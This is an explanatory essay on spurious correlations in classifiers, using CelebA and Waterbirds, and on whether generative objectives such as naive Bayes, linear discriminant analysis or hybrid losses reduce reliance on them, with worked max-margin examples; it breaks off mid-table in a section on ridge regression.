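# Spurious patterns in discriminative classifiers, and whether a generative training term reduces them

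## Two ways to train a classifier and what makes a pattern spurious

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "spam" to an email or "malignant" to a scan. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn a rule from labelled examples. The rule can fit the examples very well without being the one the developers had in mind. The usual illustration comes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. When researchers train a network on it to tell whether a person's hair is blond, the network learns to use the person's gender, because nearly all the blond people in the training photographs are women. *Mind the GAP* (2024) reports 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men in the training set, along with 71,629 women and 66,874 men whose hair is not blond.

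About 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. A network that labels every man "not blond" is therefore correct for about 98% of the men. Men make up 42% of the data, so the network needs to use hair colour for only the remaining 58%. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a standard image network on these photographs. It labelled 94.8% of new photographs correctly, but only 41.1% in the worst of the four combinations of gender and hair colour.

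*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave this failure its name. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. The paper collects cases that researchers had discussed under other names, including a cow detector that relied on grass and a pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals by a metal token in the corner of the X-ray. It also demonstrates the problem with a small network trained on images in which stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network could have separated them by shape, number of white pixels or position. It learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when stars and moons could appear anywhere.

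In that example, shape is the core feature because its relation to the label holds wherever the classifier will be used. Position is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. In CelebA, hair colour is the core feature and gender is the spurious one.

### What each kind of classifier learns

A discriminative classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of each label y given the input x. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is −log p(y|x), evaluated at the correct label. This loss does not depend on which part of the photograph the network used, so the network can reach a low loss by relying on gender if gender predicts the label well.

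A generative classifier goes the other way round. It learns p(x|y), a model of what the inputs in each class look like, and gets to the label by Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

The denominator is the same for every label, so the classifier picks the label with the largest p(x|y) p(y). It compares how probable the pixels are given a photograph of a blond person with how probable they are given a photograph of someone who isn't blond, and weights each probability by how common the label is.

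Such a classifier still uses gender as evidence, as the CelebA counts show. The difference is that it also has a model of hair to weigh against gender. Suppose a photograph contained only two facts, the person's gender and the look of the hair, and that the look of the hair did not depend on gender once the label was known. Before the classifier sees either fact, the odds are 5.7 to 1 against blond. Men are 48% of the non-blond class and under 6% of the blond class, so learning that the person is a man multiplies those odds by about 8.4, to 48 to 1 against. If the hair's pixels are a thousand times more likely under "blond" than under "not blond", the odds become about 21 to 1 in favor of blond. If bad lighting cuts that factor to ten, the classifier labels a man "not blond" and a woman with the same hair "blond".

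Many researchers have considered this an indirect way to get a label. In *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Ng and Jordan (2001) cite the learning theorist Vladimir Vapnik's advice to solve the classification problem directly, without solving a more general one first. But they also show that which approach works better can depend on the number of training examples.

The two approaches meet in the joint probability p(x, y), which factors in two ways:

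log p(x, y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x) = log p(x|y) + log p(y)

The left-hand factorisation splits the training objective into a label term, log p(y|x), which a discriminative classifier already maximises, and a generative term, log p(x), which rewards the model for assigning high probability to the inputs, whatever their label. In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) interpret these as two related tasks learned together, and point out that a small model may have to do worse on one task to do better on the other. The generative term can affect label predictions only through parameters that the two tasks share. If separate parameters produced p(y|x) and p(x), the generative term's gradient with respect to the label parameters would be zero.

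### Chance patterns and population patterns

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one without a causal link between the two variables. It can come from chance or from a third variable that affects both. Machine learning researchers mostly use the term more loosely. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found that 12 used a causal definition, while 126 objected to a correlation because it fails to generalise. Others called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, harmful, or not something a human would use. Whether a pattern counts as spurious therefore depends on what the classifier is for. Moonlight doesn't cause tides, but the moon's phase affects both, so a model that predicted tides from the brightness of the night might do fairly well.

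When considering remedies, the important distinction is between patterns that exist only in the sample and patterns that also exist in the population it was drawn from.

Chance patterns come from having many features and few examples. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) illustrates this with 60 examples and either 800 or 6,400 unrelated variables, and finds the variable that correlates most strongly with the first. By a rough calculation for independent, normally distributed variables, that largest correlation is about 0.4 with 800 variables and nearly 0.5 with 6,400. A classifier that relies on such a variable has learned nothing useful, and an ordinary test on fresh data from the same source will reveal this. Chance correlations also shrink with the square root of the sample size, so with 6,000 examples instead of 60, the largest correlation among the 800 variables would be around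 0.04.

Population patterns survive both. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces them to two origins. Some exist in the world, as when waterbirds appear mostly near water. Others come from how someone collected the data. For example, a photographer's signature can go with one kind of bird purely because of which photographs were selected. In both cases, collecting more data the same way doesn't help much. A CelebA ten times the size would have about 13,870 blond men, but they would still be 2% of the men in it, and "not blond" would still be a good guess for a man. The pattern stops holding only when the population changes, for instance when someone uses the classifier on photographs from a place where blond men are common.

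### Groups and worst-group accuracy

An ordinary test set, which researchers call in-distribution, is a random portion of the original data held out before training. It can't show whether a classifier relies on a population pattern, because the pattern holds there too. Out-of-distribution tests use data from a different source. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, distinguish tests in which the mix of known cases changes from tests in which the whole setting changes, such as tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training data.

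When the suspected feature is known, a simpler option is to divide the test set into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, and report the lowest accuracy of any group, called worst-group accuracy. The invented figures below show what this measure adds.

| Group | Test photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 4,400 | 4,180 | 95.0% |
| Men, not blond | 4,000 | 3,940 | 98.5% |
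| Women, blond | 1,500 | 1,350 | 90.0% |
| Men, blond | 100 | 30 | 30.0% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95.0% |

The classifier's average accuracy is 95%, and its worst-group accuracy is 30%. Classifying every blond man correctly would raise the average by only 0.7 points, so someone choosing between models on average accuracy has almost no reason to prefer the one that uses hair. If the four groups were equally common, the same classifier's average accuracy would be 78.4%.

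Researchers also distinguish majority groups, in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, from minority groups, in which it disagrees. These names fit Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, where 95% of the 4,795 training images have the expected background and only 56 show a waterbird on land. They fit CelebA less well, because women who aren't blond go against the pattern but are the largest group.

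Worst-group accuracy is often imprecise because the worst group is small. CelebA's test set, for example, contains 180 blond men. An accuracy of 41% on that group has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, so a gap of a few points between two methods is weak evidence by itself that one is better.

A model can also do better out of distribution just because it is more accurate in general. To separate this from a gain in robustness, researchers plot out-of-distribution accuracy against in-distribution accuracy for many models. After rescaling the accuracies, the points often fall near a straight line. A new model's effective robustness is how far it sits above that line.

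### Why curing one pattern can leave the other

Regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data, is a standard way to reduce a model's reliance on chance patterns. Sagawa and colleagues tried it on CelebA by making the penalty on large weights a thousand times stronger. Average accuracy was 95.7% on the training photographs and 95.8% on new ones, so it showed no overfitting. But worst-group accuracy was 37.8%, slightly lower than the 41.1% without the stronger penalty.

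The two kinds of pattern can also work together, as in their original network, which was trained with the usual weak penalty. Even in its worst group, it classified 99.9% of the training photographs correctly. Presumably it used gender to classify most of the men, then fitted the blond men using details specific to each picture, which did not help on new pictures.

One can break the link between gender and hair colour by discarding photographs until all four groups are the same size. But the smallest group, blond men, has only 1,387 photographs, so this leaves 5,548 out of 162,770, and a smaller sample has more chance patterns in it.

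In pre-training, a network learns from a large general dataset before it is trained on the task. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) argue in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* that this mostly helps with inputs unlike any in the training data, rather than with either of the problems above. They start from logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. If the training inputs vary only in some directions, the training data determine the weights in those directions, and the starting weights matter only in the rest. Gender and hair colour both vary in CelebA, so better starting weights would change nothing there. The theorem assumes data that the classifier can't separate perfectly, and large networks usually can separate theirs, so I rely more on the experiments, which support the same conclusion. When the researchers tinted images so that the colour went with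 the label in training but not in testing, pre-trained models had almost no effective robustness. On CelebA, a pre-trained model gained little from fine-tuning on the full training set. The same model became much more robust after fine-tuning on 64 images, half of them copies of the other half with the hair colour changed.

Neither pre-trained model in the tint experiment had learned to generate images, so the result doesn't settle what generative pre-training can do. But it is a reason not to assume that starting from a pre-trained model removes a population pattern.

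### Three versions of the generative remedy

People who propose "adding a generative objective" can mean quite different things.

One option is to drop the discriminative loss and train a fully generative classifier, which learns p(x|y) and uses Bayes' rule to compute p(y|x). This takes more compute at test time, because the model has to score the input once for every possible label.

Another is to keep the label loss and add a generative term to it, in one network with shared parameters. This gives a hybrid objective:

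loss = −log p(y|x) − α log p(x)

With α = 0 this is an ordinary discriminative classifier, and with α = 1 it is the joint objective. The weight matters a lot in practice because an image has thousands of pixel values and only one label, so the generative term can easily outweigh the label term. Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) handle this in *Chroma-VAE* by putting a multiplier on the label term.

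The remaining version pre-trains the network generatively on inputs alone, then trains on labels without the generative term. In the second stage, developers can freeze the features and train a classifier on top, as Yang and colleagues did for one of their comparisons. They can also let the label loss change the whole network, but then nothing in the loss requires the network to keep what it learned about the inputs.

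A language model that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time can be either a generative classifier or a hybrid, depending on where the label is placed in the sequence. If the label comes first, the model predicts the text given the label, p(x|y), and is a generative classifier. If the label comes last, the model predicts the text without knowing the label, p(x), and then the label given the text, p(y|x), which makes it a hybrid. Kasa and colleagues call this second arrangement pseudo-generative. The two are easy to confuse because the architecture and the loss on each token can be the same in both.

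### The hypothesis

A discriminative classifier can bring its loss close to zero using a few spurious features, which leaves little training signal for learning anything else. Li and colleagues argue that a generative model must learn the core features as well, because its objective is to model the whole input. For example, a model of photographs of blond people that got gender right but hair wrong would represent those photographs poorly.

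I find this plausible as an account of what the model represents, but less convincing as an account of how it decides. Geirhos and colleagues had warned that learning to generate data forces a network to model every variation in it, but needn't produce features that are useful for another task, let alone ones that generalise. The gap between what the model represents and how it decides is widest for the hybrid objective. A fully generative classifier models the pixels given the label, so what it learns about hair directly affects its comparison between "blond" and "not blond", as does what it learns about gender. The hybrid objective's generative term, log p(x), doesn't contain the label, so a network could model hair perfectly and its label prediction could still depend on gender.

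## Logistic regression and naive Bayes when examples are few

Suppose a researcher has 32 examples, half from each of two classes, and measures 1,000 features unrelated to the class. If the features are normally distributed, each has about a 1 in 900 chance of a correlation with the label of at least 0.55 in either direction. The strongest of the 1,000 correlations will therefore typically be a little over 0.55.

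A rule based on that one feature would label about three-quarters of the 32 examples correctly, and half of any new ones. A rule that combines many irrelevant features can label all 32 correctly. Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how often this is possible. Take m points in d dimensions, and count how many of the 2^m ways of dividing them into two classes a flat plane through the origin can separate. As long as every set of d or fewer points is linearly independent, the answer depends only on m and d:

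C(m, d) = 2 × the sum of (m − 1 choose i) for i from 0 to d − 1

The proof in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) adds the points one at a time. For some of the existing divisions, a separating plane can pass through the new point. Tilting that plane slightly can put the point on either side, so each of these divisions becomes two. Each remaining division stays as one. Forcing the plane through a given point removes one dimension, so C(m, d − 1) of the C(m, d) divisions become two, and C(m + 1, d) = C(m, d) + C(m, d − 1).

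When there are no more points than dimensions, the formula gives 2^m, which is every possible division. A plane can therefore separate any of the 4.3 billion labellings of 32 points in 1,000 dimensions, including those assigned by coin flips. In 32 dimensions, it can separate half the labellings of 64 points and fewer than one in ten million of the labellings of 128 points. Perfect training accuracy would be strong evidence of a real pattern with 128 points and 32 features, but it is no evidence with 32 points and 1,000 features.

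The cross-entropy loss doesn't help to choose between these planes. Once a plane separates the classes, multiplying its weights by a large enough number brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero, whether the plane relies on a core feature or on chance correlations. Some of the datasets in Ng and Jordan's experiments were separable, and for those they drew separating planes at random and reported the average error.

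### Two ways to fit a linear rule

Ng and Jordan compared logistic regression with naive Bayes, a simple generative classifier. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

p(y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

Training adjusts all the weights w and the constant b together to fit the labels. Naive Bayes instead assumes that the features are independent of one another within each class. This makes p(x|y) a product with one factor per feature, so the logarithm of the odds in favour of class 1 is a sum:

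log [p(y = 1) / p(y = 0)] + Σ log [p(xᵢ | y = 1) / p(xᵢ | y = 0)]

For yes-or-no features, fitting this model only requires counting. If the word "invoice" appears in 30 of 100 spam emails and 10 of 100 others, its presence in a new email adds log 3 to the score for spam. Researchers usually add a small number to each count so that a word missing from one class in the training data doesn't get a probability of zero. For continuous features, Ng and Jordan used normal distributions, with a separate mean for each class and a variance that the classes share. In both cases the score is linear in the features, so naive Bayes and logistic regression select from the same set of rules and differ only in how they use the training data to select one.

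The independence assumption in naive Bayes is usually false, which can reduce its accuracy. If a dataset lists the same measurement twice, naive Bayes counts the evidence twice, while logistic regression can split the weight between the two copies. With unlimited data, a discriminative method that minimises the number of errors reaches the lowest error of any linear rule, which naive Bayes can at best match. Ng and Jordan analysed logistic regression in this error-minimising form, although in practice it minimises cross-entropy.

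### Why naive Bayes can need fewer examples

Logistic regression is guaranteed to get close to the error of the best linear rule if the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of features. Ng and Jordan proved that naive Bayes can get close to its own best error with a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

The proof starts with the individual probability estimates in naive Bayes, which are simple frequencies. The chance that a frequency is off by more than a given amount falls exponentially as examples accumulate. With d features there are 2d frequencies, so the chance that at least one is off is at most 2d times the chance for a single frequency. Because that chance falls exponentially, a few more examples offset the factor of 2d. Under the standard bound, getting every frequency within 0.1 of its true value with 95% confidence takes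 565 examples per class for 1,000 features, and 910 for a million.

Accurate estimates do not guarantee accurate labels, because the score is a sum of d terms whose errors can add up. An error in the score changes the label only if the ideal score, the one with perfectly estimated probabilities, is close enough to zero. Ng and Jordan therefore need the ideal score's distance from zero to grow in proportion to d for most inputs. To get this, they assume that some fixed fraction of the features carries information about the label, and that correlations between features don't make the score vary too much within a class. They also assume that neither class is extremely rare and that no feature is nearly constant within a class.

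The linear and logarithmic requirements are hard to compare directly, because the linear one for logistic regression is a worst case over all distributions, while the logarithmic one for naive Bayes holds only for distributions that meet these conditions. On those distributions, logistic regression might also need fewer examples than the linear requirement. Naive Bayes may also have a high error even at its best, in which case reaching that error with few examples is of little use.

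The theory predicts that naive Bayes should do better with few examples and that logistic regression should overtake it as the training set grows. Ng and Jordan tested this on 15 datasets from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine, eight with continuous features and seven with discrete ones, averaging over 1,000 random splits at each training size. The results matched the prediction on most datasets. On a few, logistic regression never caught up, which Ng and Jordan attributed to the datasets being too small.

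That explanation is plausible, since one of the datasets has only 24 examples. But it means those datasets don't confirm the prediction either. In *Comment on “On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers”*, Xue and Titterington (2008) counted six such cases in the original results, two continuous and four discrete.

### Efron's smaller gap

Long before this, statisticians had found a much smaller difference between generative and discriminative methods. Bradley Efron (1975) considered two normally distributed classes with different means but the same covariance matrix (the table of variances and correlations). Linear discriminant analysis, a generative method, estimates the means and the full covariance matrix and derives a boundary from them. In this setting, both linear discriminant analysis and logistic regression converge to the best possible boundary, so they differ only in how fast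 they converge.

Efron measured this using each method's excess error, which is its error beyond the unavoidable minimum. The efficiency of logistic regression is the excess error of linear discriminant analysis divided by that of logistic regression, in large samples. Lee and Wang give his figures for equally common classes in *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?* The last column below is derived from those figures, using the fact that excess error is inversely proportional to the number of examples.

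| Distance between class means, in standard deviations | Lowest possible error | Efficiency of logistic regression | Examples needed relative to linear discriminant analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 0.995 | 1.01 times |
| 2 | 15.9% | 0.899 | 1.11 times |
| 3 | 6.7% | 0.641 | 1.56 times |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.343 | 2.92 times |

Logistic regression is least efficient relative to linear discriminant analysis when the classes are easy to tell apart. Most examples are then far from the boundary and have little influence on where logistic regression places it, whereas linear discriminant analysis uses every example to estimate the means. Unequal class sizes can lower the relative efficiency further. With the means three standard deviations apart and a very large number of features, it falls from 0.641 with equal classes to 0.511 when one class supplies 90% of the examples.

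Even so, a threefold difference in the number of examples needed is much smaller than the gap between log d and d. Ng and Jordan attributed the discrepancy to the covariance matrix, which linear discriminant analysis has to invert. With fewer examples than features, the estimated matrix has no inverse. A generative method that models correlations therefore can't learn much faster than logistic regression, and only one that leaves them out can reach the logarithmic rate.

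### Generative modelling or a simpler model?

This makes it unclear how much generative modelling contributes to the result. Xue and Titterington argued that naive Bayes is a poor comparison for logistic regression because it assumes independent features and logistic regression doesn't. They also argued that results for this pair may not extend to generative and discriminative classifiers in general. They repeated the experiments and added linear discriminant analysis with the full covariance matrix.

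The independence version showed the two regimes on all eight continuous datasets, in some cases after less useful features had been removed. The full version showed them on six of the eight. Naive Bayes showed them on only three of the seven discrete datasets.

They also simulated 16 datasets with two features each. When the data fitted the assumptions of linear discriminant analysis, logistic regression didn't overtake it at any sample size they tried. When the data were heavily skewed, logistic regression was better in large samples, but linear discriminant analysis had no convincing advantage in small ones. Xue and Titterington concluded that the choice depends on whether one has more trust in the model of the inputs and labels together or in the model of the label given the input. They suggested that naive Bayes may learn quickly because it is too simple for the data, which introduces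 bias but leaves less to estimate.

This is a good objection to reading the theorem as a general law about generative classifiers, but it is weaker evidence about very small samples. Xue and Titterington plotted results only for training sets with more examples than features, because their logistic regression software couldn't estimate all the weights otherwise. Two features are also too few to show whether the required number of examples grows with the number of features, d, or with log d.

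### Many classes and pre-trained features

In *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) extended Ng and Jordan's theory, which covered only two classes and assumed that logistic regression minimises errors directly. They proved a bound that converts excess cross-entropy into excess error, which let them analyse logistic regression as people train it, by minimising cross-entropy. For any fixed number of classes, they found, as Ng and Jordan had, that a number of examples proportional to log d is enough for naive Bayes, against d for logistic regression.

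Their assumptions resemble the earlier ones. A fixed fraction of the features must differ between any two classes, and for logistic regression, some linear rule must come close to the lowest possible cross-entropy. The second assumption is more plausible for features from a pre-trained network than for raw pixels, because pre-training often makes classes almost linearly separable.

To test the theory on such features, they froze seven pre-trained vision networks and fitted both classifiers to the networks' outputs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. They drew five random samples for each training size. Naive Bayes approached its own final error faster in all 14 combinations of network and dataset, but the two regimes appeared in only about half of them, mostly those where the network had learned from labelled or captioned images rather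 than from images alone.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that training a network on labels or captions produces features that differ more between classes, which in their theory lets naive Bayes approach its best accuracy with fewer examples. Their measurements only partly support this. On CIFAR-10, the smallest difference between classes was 0.203 for CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, and 0.004 for ViT, which was trained on labels. Three of the four networks trained on images alone scored higher than ViT on this measure. Yet with ViT's features, naive Bayes was more accurate when examples were few and logistic regression was more accurate when there were more, on both datasets.

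Faster convergence doesn't by itself make naive Bayes the better classifier, but the idea has inspired new losses for ordinary discriminative networks, such as the one Zhan, Zhou and Shen (2026) propose in *Generative Cross-Entropy*.

### When most features are irrelevant

With 1,000 features, linear discriminant analysis has to estimate 500,500 variances and covariances. A sample of 32 examples has no variation in most directions and, by chance, very little in some others. Inverting the covariance matrix gives the most weight to the directions with the least variation, so chance patterns in the sample can dominate the classifier. Peter Bickel and Elizaveta Levina (2004) proved that the error of linear discriminant analysis tends to 50% as the ratio of features to examples grows, according to *Sequential Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions Using Individual Discriminant Functions*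 (2022).

Bickel and Levina addressed this by ignoring the correlations, even when they exist. The resulting independence rule is naive Bayes with normal distributions, and it needs only 1,000 variances and 2,000 class means. They showed that, under broad conditions, it does much better than the full rule when there are many features.

Ignoring correlations can also throw away useful information. Fan, Feng and Tong (2010), in *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space*, point out that a feature can help even if its average is the same in both classes. Suppose one measurement has class means two standard deviations apart, and a second has the same mean in both classes but a correlation of 0.9 with the first within each class, so it mostly records the noise in the first. Their formula gives an error of 15.9% for the first measurement alone and 1.1% for the best rule that uses both.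 The independence rule gives the second measurement no weight, so its error stays at 15.9%.

Uncertainty in the means is a more serious problem for the independence rule. Fan and Fan (2008) showed in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* that small errors in thousands of estimated means can make the rule no better than random guessing.

The 32 examples now have one core feature, whose class means are three standard deviations apart. All the other features are irrelevant and uncorrelated. With 16 examples per class, the estimated class means of an irrelevant feature typically differ by about 0.35 standard deviations, and the rule treats that difference as real. For a new example, the core feature moves the score by 4.5 in the right direction on average, while the 999 irrelevant features together add random noise with a standard deviation of about 11.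 Fan and Fan's formula gives the following approximate errors.

| Features, including the core feature | Error of the independence rule |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7% |
| 10 | 8% |
| 100 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 35% |
| 10,000 | 45% |

The core feature is equally informative in every row, and a rule using it alone would be wrong about 7% of the time. So even a generative classifier this simple can also learn chance patterns.

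This is consistent with Ng and Jordan's finding that naive Bayes copes well with many features, because they assume that a fixed fraction of the features is informative. Fan and Fan measure the total signal by squaring the distance between the class means for each feature, in standard deviations, and adding up the squares. The independence rule approaches guessing when this total is small compared with the square root of d/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of training examples. With a single core feature, the total stays fixed as irrelevant features are added, so the rule eventually approaches guessing. If a fixed fraction of the features is informative, the total grows in proportion to d, which is faster than the square root grows.

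If all 1,000 features had class means 0.2 standard deviations apart, any one of them alone would give the right label only 54% of the time. By the same formula, the independence rule, again trained on 32 examples, would combine them into a classifier with an error of about 6%. Whether naive Bayes suits a problem with few examples therefore depends heavily on whether the evidence is spread over many features or concentrated in a few.

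Other linear rules have the same problem. Fan and Fan also proved that projecting the data onto a randomly chosen direction and classifying by the nearer class mean almost always gives an error that tends to 50%, provided the total signal is small relative to the number of features.

Their solution is to select features before classifying. They rank the features by a t-statistic, which divides the difference between the two sample means by its standard error, and apply the independence rule to the highest-ranked features. They proved that this can almost certainly find all the informative features if the signals are not too weak for the sample size. In the example above, the core feature has a correlation of about 0.83 with the label, while the highest correlation that an irrelevant feature reaches by chance is about 0.55. If the core feature's class means were only one standard deviation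 apart, its correlation would be about 0.45, and an irrelevant feature would usually rank first.

### The same distribution in training and testing

All these results concern new examples from the same distribution as the training examples. A spurious feature that predicts the label throughout that distribution is informative by this standard, so feature selection would be right to keep it.

In an example with two equally common classes and two yes-or-no features, a core feature agrees with the label 90% of the time and a spurious one 95% of the time, independently within each class. Naive Bayes's independence assumption therefore holds exactly, so with enough data naive Bayes and logistic regression learn the same weights, log 9 for the core feature and log 19 for the spurious one. Because the spurious feature has the larger weight, both classifiers predict the class it indicates whenever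 the two features disagree.

Their accuracy is 95%, the best possible on this distribution, but they mislabel every example in the minority groups, so their worst-group accuracy is zero. If the spurious feature agreed with the label only half the time in a new setting, their accuracy would drop to 50%, while a rule based on the core feature would still get 90%. Modelling the inputs doesn't help here, even though the model is correct. Any advantage would have to come before the estimates converge, when noise features affect predictions along with the core and spurious ones, as in the Gaussian data Li and colleagues used to study linear discriminant analysis.

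## Gaussian data with one reliable feature, one spurious feature and many noise features

The Gaussian data that Li and colleagues used have two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and three kinds of feature:

- The core feature is normally distributed with mean y and standard deviation σ.
- The spurious feature equals yB with probability 0.9 and −yB otherwise, where the constant B sets its size.
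- About 1,000 noise features are normally distributed around zero in both classes.

In the main version σ is 0.15, so the sign of the core feature matches the label practically every time. The sign of the spurious feature matches it 90% of the time, whatever B is. A rule based on the core feature alone would be almost perfect in every group, so if a trained classifier does badly on the minority groups, the cause is how its weights were set in training.

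Versions of this task differ slightly in the spurious feature. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, gave the spurious feature its own Gaussian noise. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, used a spurious feature with only two values, such as a background that is either grass or sand.

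### Why a max-margin classifier uses the spurious feature

When a plane can separate the training examples by class, unregularised logistic regression approaches the max-margin solution, the boundary farthest from the nearest training points. Equivalently, this solution has the smallest sum of squared weights among all weight vectors w that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side, meaning y(w·x) ≥ 1.

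A spurious correlation alone doesn't make this solution use the spurious feature. Nagarajan and colleagues show this with a case in which the core feature equals y exactly and there is no noise. The training data then contain only four distinct points. A core weight of 1 and a spurious weight of 0 give all four a score of exactly 1. Any positive spurious weight would lower the scores of the minority points, and the core weight would have to rise to make up for it. So the max-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature, even if it agrees with the label in 99% of the examples. (Gradient descent can take extremely long to get there, which is a separate problem.)

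The four points lack variety. Nagarajan and colleagues fitted max-margin classifiers to growing samples of handwritten digits and small photographs, and found that larger samples needed larger weights. They suspect that larger samples contain more of the difficult examples, but they assume the pattern rather than derive it. A small minority group can therefore be fitted by itself with small weights. A classifier can use the spurious feature for the majority and add a little weight to fit the minority, which may take less weight in total than fitting everything without the spurious feature.

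Their theorem puts limits on the result. Let κ be the length of the smallest weight vector that fits the minority without the spurious feature, divided by the length of the smallest one that fits the whole training set without it. With B = 1, and leaving out some small correction terms, the spurious weight satisfies:

1 − 2√κ ≤ w_spurious ≤ 1/κ − 1

If κ is 0.04, the spurious weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the spurious feature then lowers an example's score by 1.2, which is enough to mislabel an example that had a score of 1. If κ is 0.9, the spurious weight is at most 0.11.

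They checked this on a task that separates the first five digits from the last five, with one added feature representing background colour. At test time they reversed the relation between colour and label. Accuracy was lower when that relation had been stronger in training.

### A worked example with 32 training examples

Suppose there are 32 training examples, 3 of them in the minority groups, with B = 1 and 1,024 noise features of variance 0.36. Each example's noise features form a vector with squared length about 1,024 × 0.36 = 369. The vectors of two different examples are almost at right angles, and their inner product is typically about 3% of that squared length.

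This makes it possible to memorise individual examples. Adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to the weights raises that example's score and barely affects the others. Raising the score by m this way adds m²/369 to the sum of squared weights. Doing this for all 32 examples adds 0.087m², compared with m² through the core feature. The solution with the smallest sum of squared weights uses both the noise vectors and the core feature.

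If c is the core weight and s the spurious weight, and the core feature's small variation is ignored, the majority examples still need 1 − c − s from their noise vectors and the minority examples need 1 − c + s. The sum to minimise is:

c² + s² + [29(1 − c − s)² + 3(1 − c + s)²] / 369

The minimum is at c = 0.076 and s = 0.060. The table compares it with the best solutions that leave out one or both of these features. The accuracies are for new examples and are calculated as if the noise vectors were exactly orthogonal.

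| Features used | Core weight | Spurious weight | Sum of squared weights | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0 | 0 | 0.087 | 50% | 50% |
| Spurious and noise | 0 | 0.065 | 0.082 | 65% | 35% |
| Core and noise | 0.080 | 0 | 0.080 | 69% | 69% |
| All three | 0.076 | 0.060 | 0.076 | 81% | 54% |

The classifiers in all four rows fit the training data perfectly. Logistic regression approaches the last one because it has the smallest weights. That classifier also has the highest average accuracy, at 78% against 69% for the one that leaves out the spurious feature, so it would score best on an in-distribution test. However, it loses 15 points on the minority.

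Even in the last row, noise supplies 86% of the score needed for a majority training example and 98% of the score needed for a minority one, so the classifier has memorised nearly everything, especially the minority examples.

The outcome depends strongly on the noise variance and the size of the spurious feature. With a noise variance of 0.01 instead of 0.36, memorising an example requires 36 times the squared weight norm. The weights become roughly 0.61 and 0.24, and the classifier labels nearly every new example correctly in both groups. With the original noise and B = 5, even a small weight on the spurious feature has a large effect on the score. The classifier then labels nearly every majority example correctly and nearly every minority example incorrectly, and its average accuracy is 90%. The larger B only rescales the spurious feature, as a change of units would, so the feature predicts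 the label no better than before.

### Larger models and more memorising

Sagawa and colleagues studied why making a model larger can improve its average accuracy but reduce its accuracy on the worst group. In their version of the task, the core feature is noisy, so a classifier that relies on it alone gets a fixed fraction of all the training examples wrong and has to memorise them. One that relies on the nearly noiseless spurious feature has to memorise only the minority examples. When the minority is small enough, relying on the spurious feature requires smaller weights.

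They proved that this can make the max-margin classifier worse than guessing on the worst group. With enough noise features, the worst-group error is very likely to be at least two-thirds if at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples are in the majority, there are at least 100 minority examples, the core feature's variance is at least 1, and the spurious feature has very little noise. With no noise features and a loss that counts each group equally, the worst-group error can stay below a quarter.

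Simulations showed the same pattern with a less extreme majority of 90%. They used 3,000 examples with 100 core and 100 spurious features, and the core features had 100 times the variance of the spurious ones. The model was a logistic regression on the outputs of a layer with fixed random weights, so the researchers could make it larger by adding outputs to that layer. The lowest worst-group error was 28.5%, in a model too small to fit all the training data. In the largest models it levelled off at around 55%, even though their average error was lower. When the groups were the same size, or when the spurious features carried no information, the largest models did best on the worst group as well.

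The pattern also appeared in photographs. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while wide networks that fitted every training photograph had errors above 60%. The loss for all of these networks gave each group, such as blond men, the same total weight. When a linear classifier can separate its training data, such weights don't change the boundary it eventually learns, because the max-margin boundary depends on the positions of the nearest points and not on their weights.

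Removing majority examples moves the boundary. Sagawa and colleagues cut CelebA down to equal-sized groups and trained a large network on it, which had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The narrow network had errors of 25.6% and 11.3%, respectively. The extra chance patterns in the smaller sample caused less error than the population pattern did.

### A penalty on large weights can increase reliance

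If small weights are part of the problem, an explicit penalty on large weights might add to it. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, studied this for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty of λ times the sum of squared weights. In their model, the label depends only on the core features and random error. The spurious features are correlated with the core features but give no further information about the label once the core features are known.

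They measured reliance by replacing an example's core features with those of an unrelated example and checking whether the prediction still varied with the original label. Average reliance was exactly zero when they used no penalty and had more examples than features, but it was usually positive when they used a penalty.

To see why, suppose there is one core feature and one spurious feature, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Suppose also that the label equals the core feature and data are unlimited.

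| Penalty λ | Core weight | Spurious weight |
|---|---|---|
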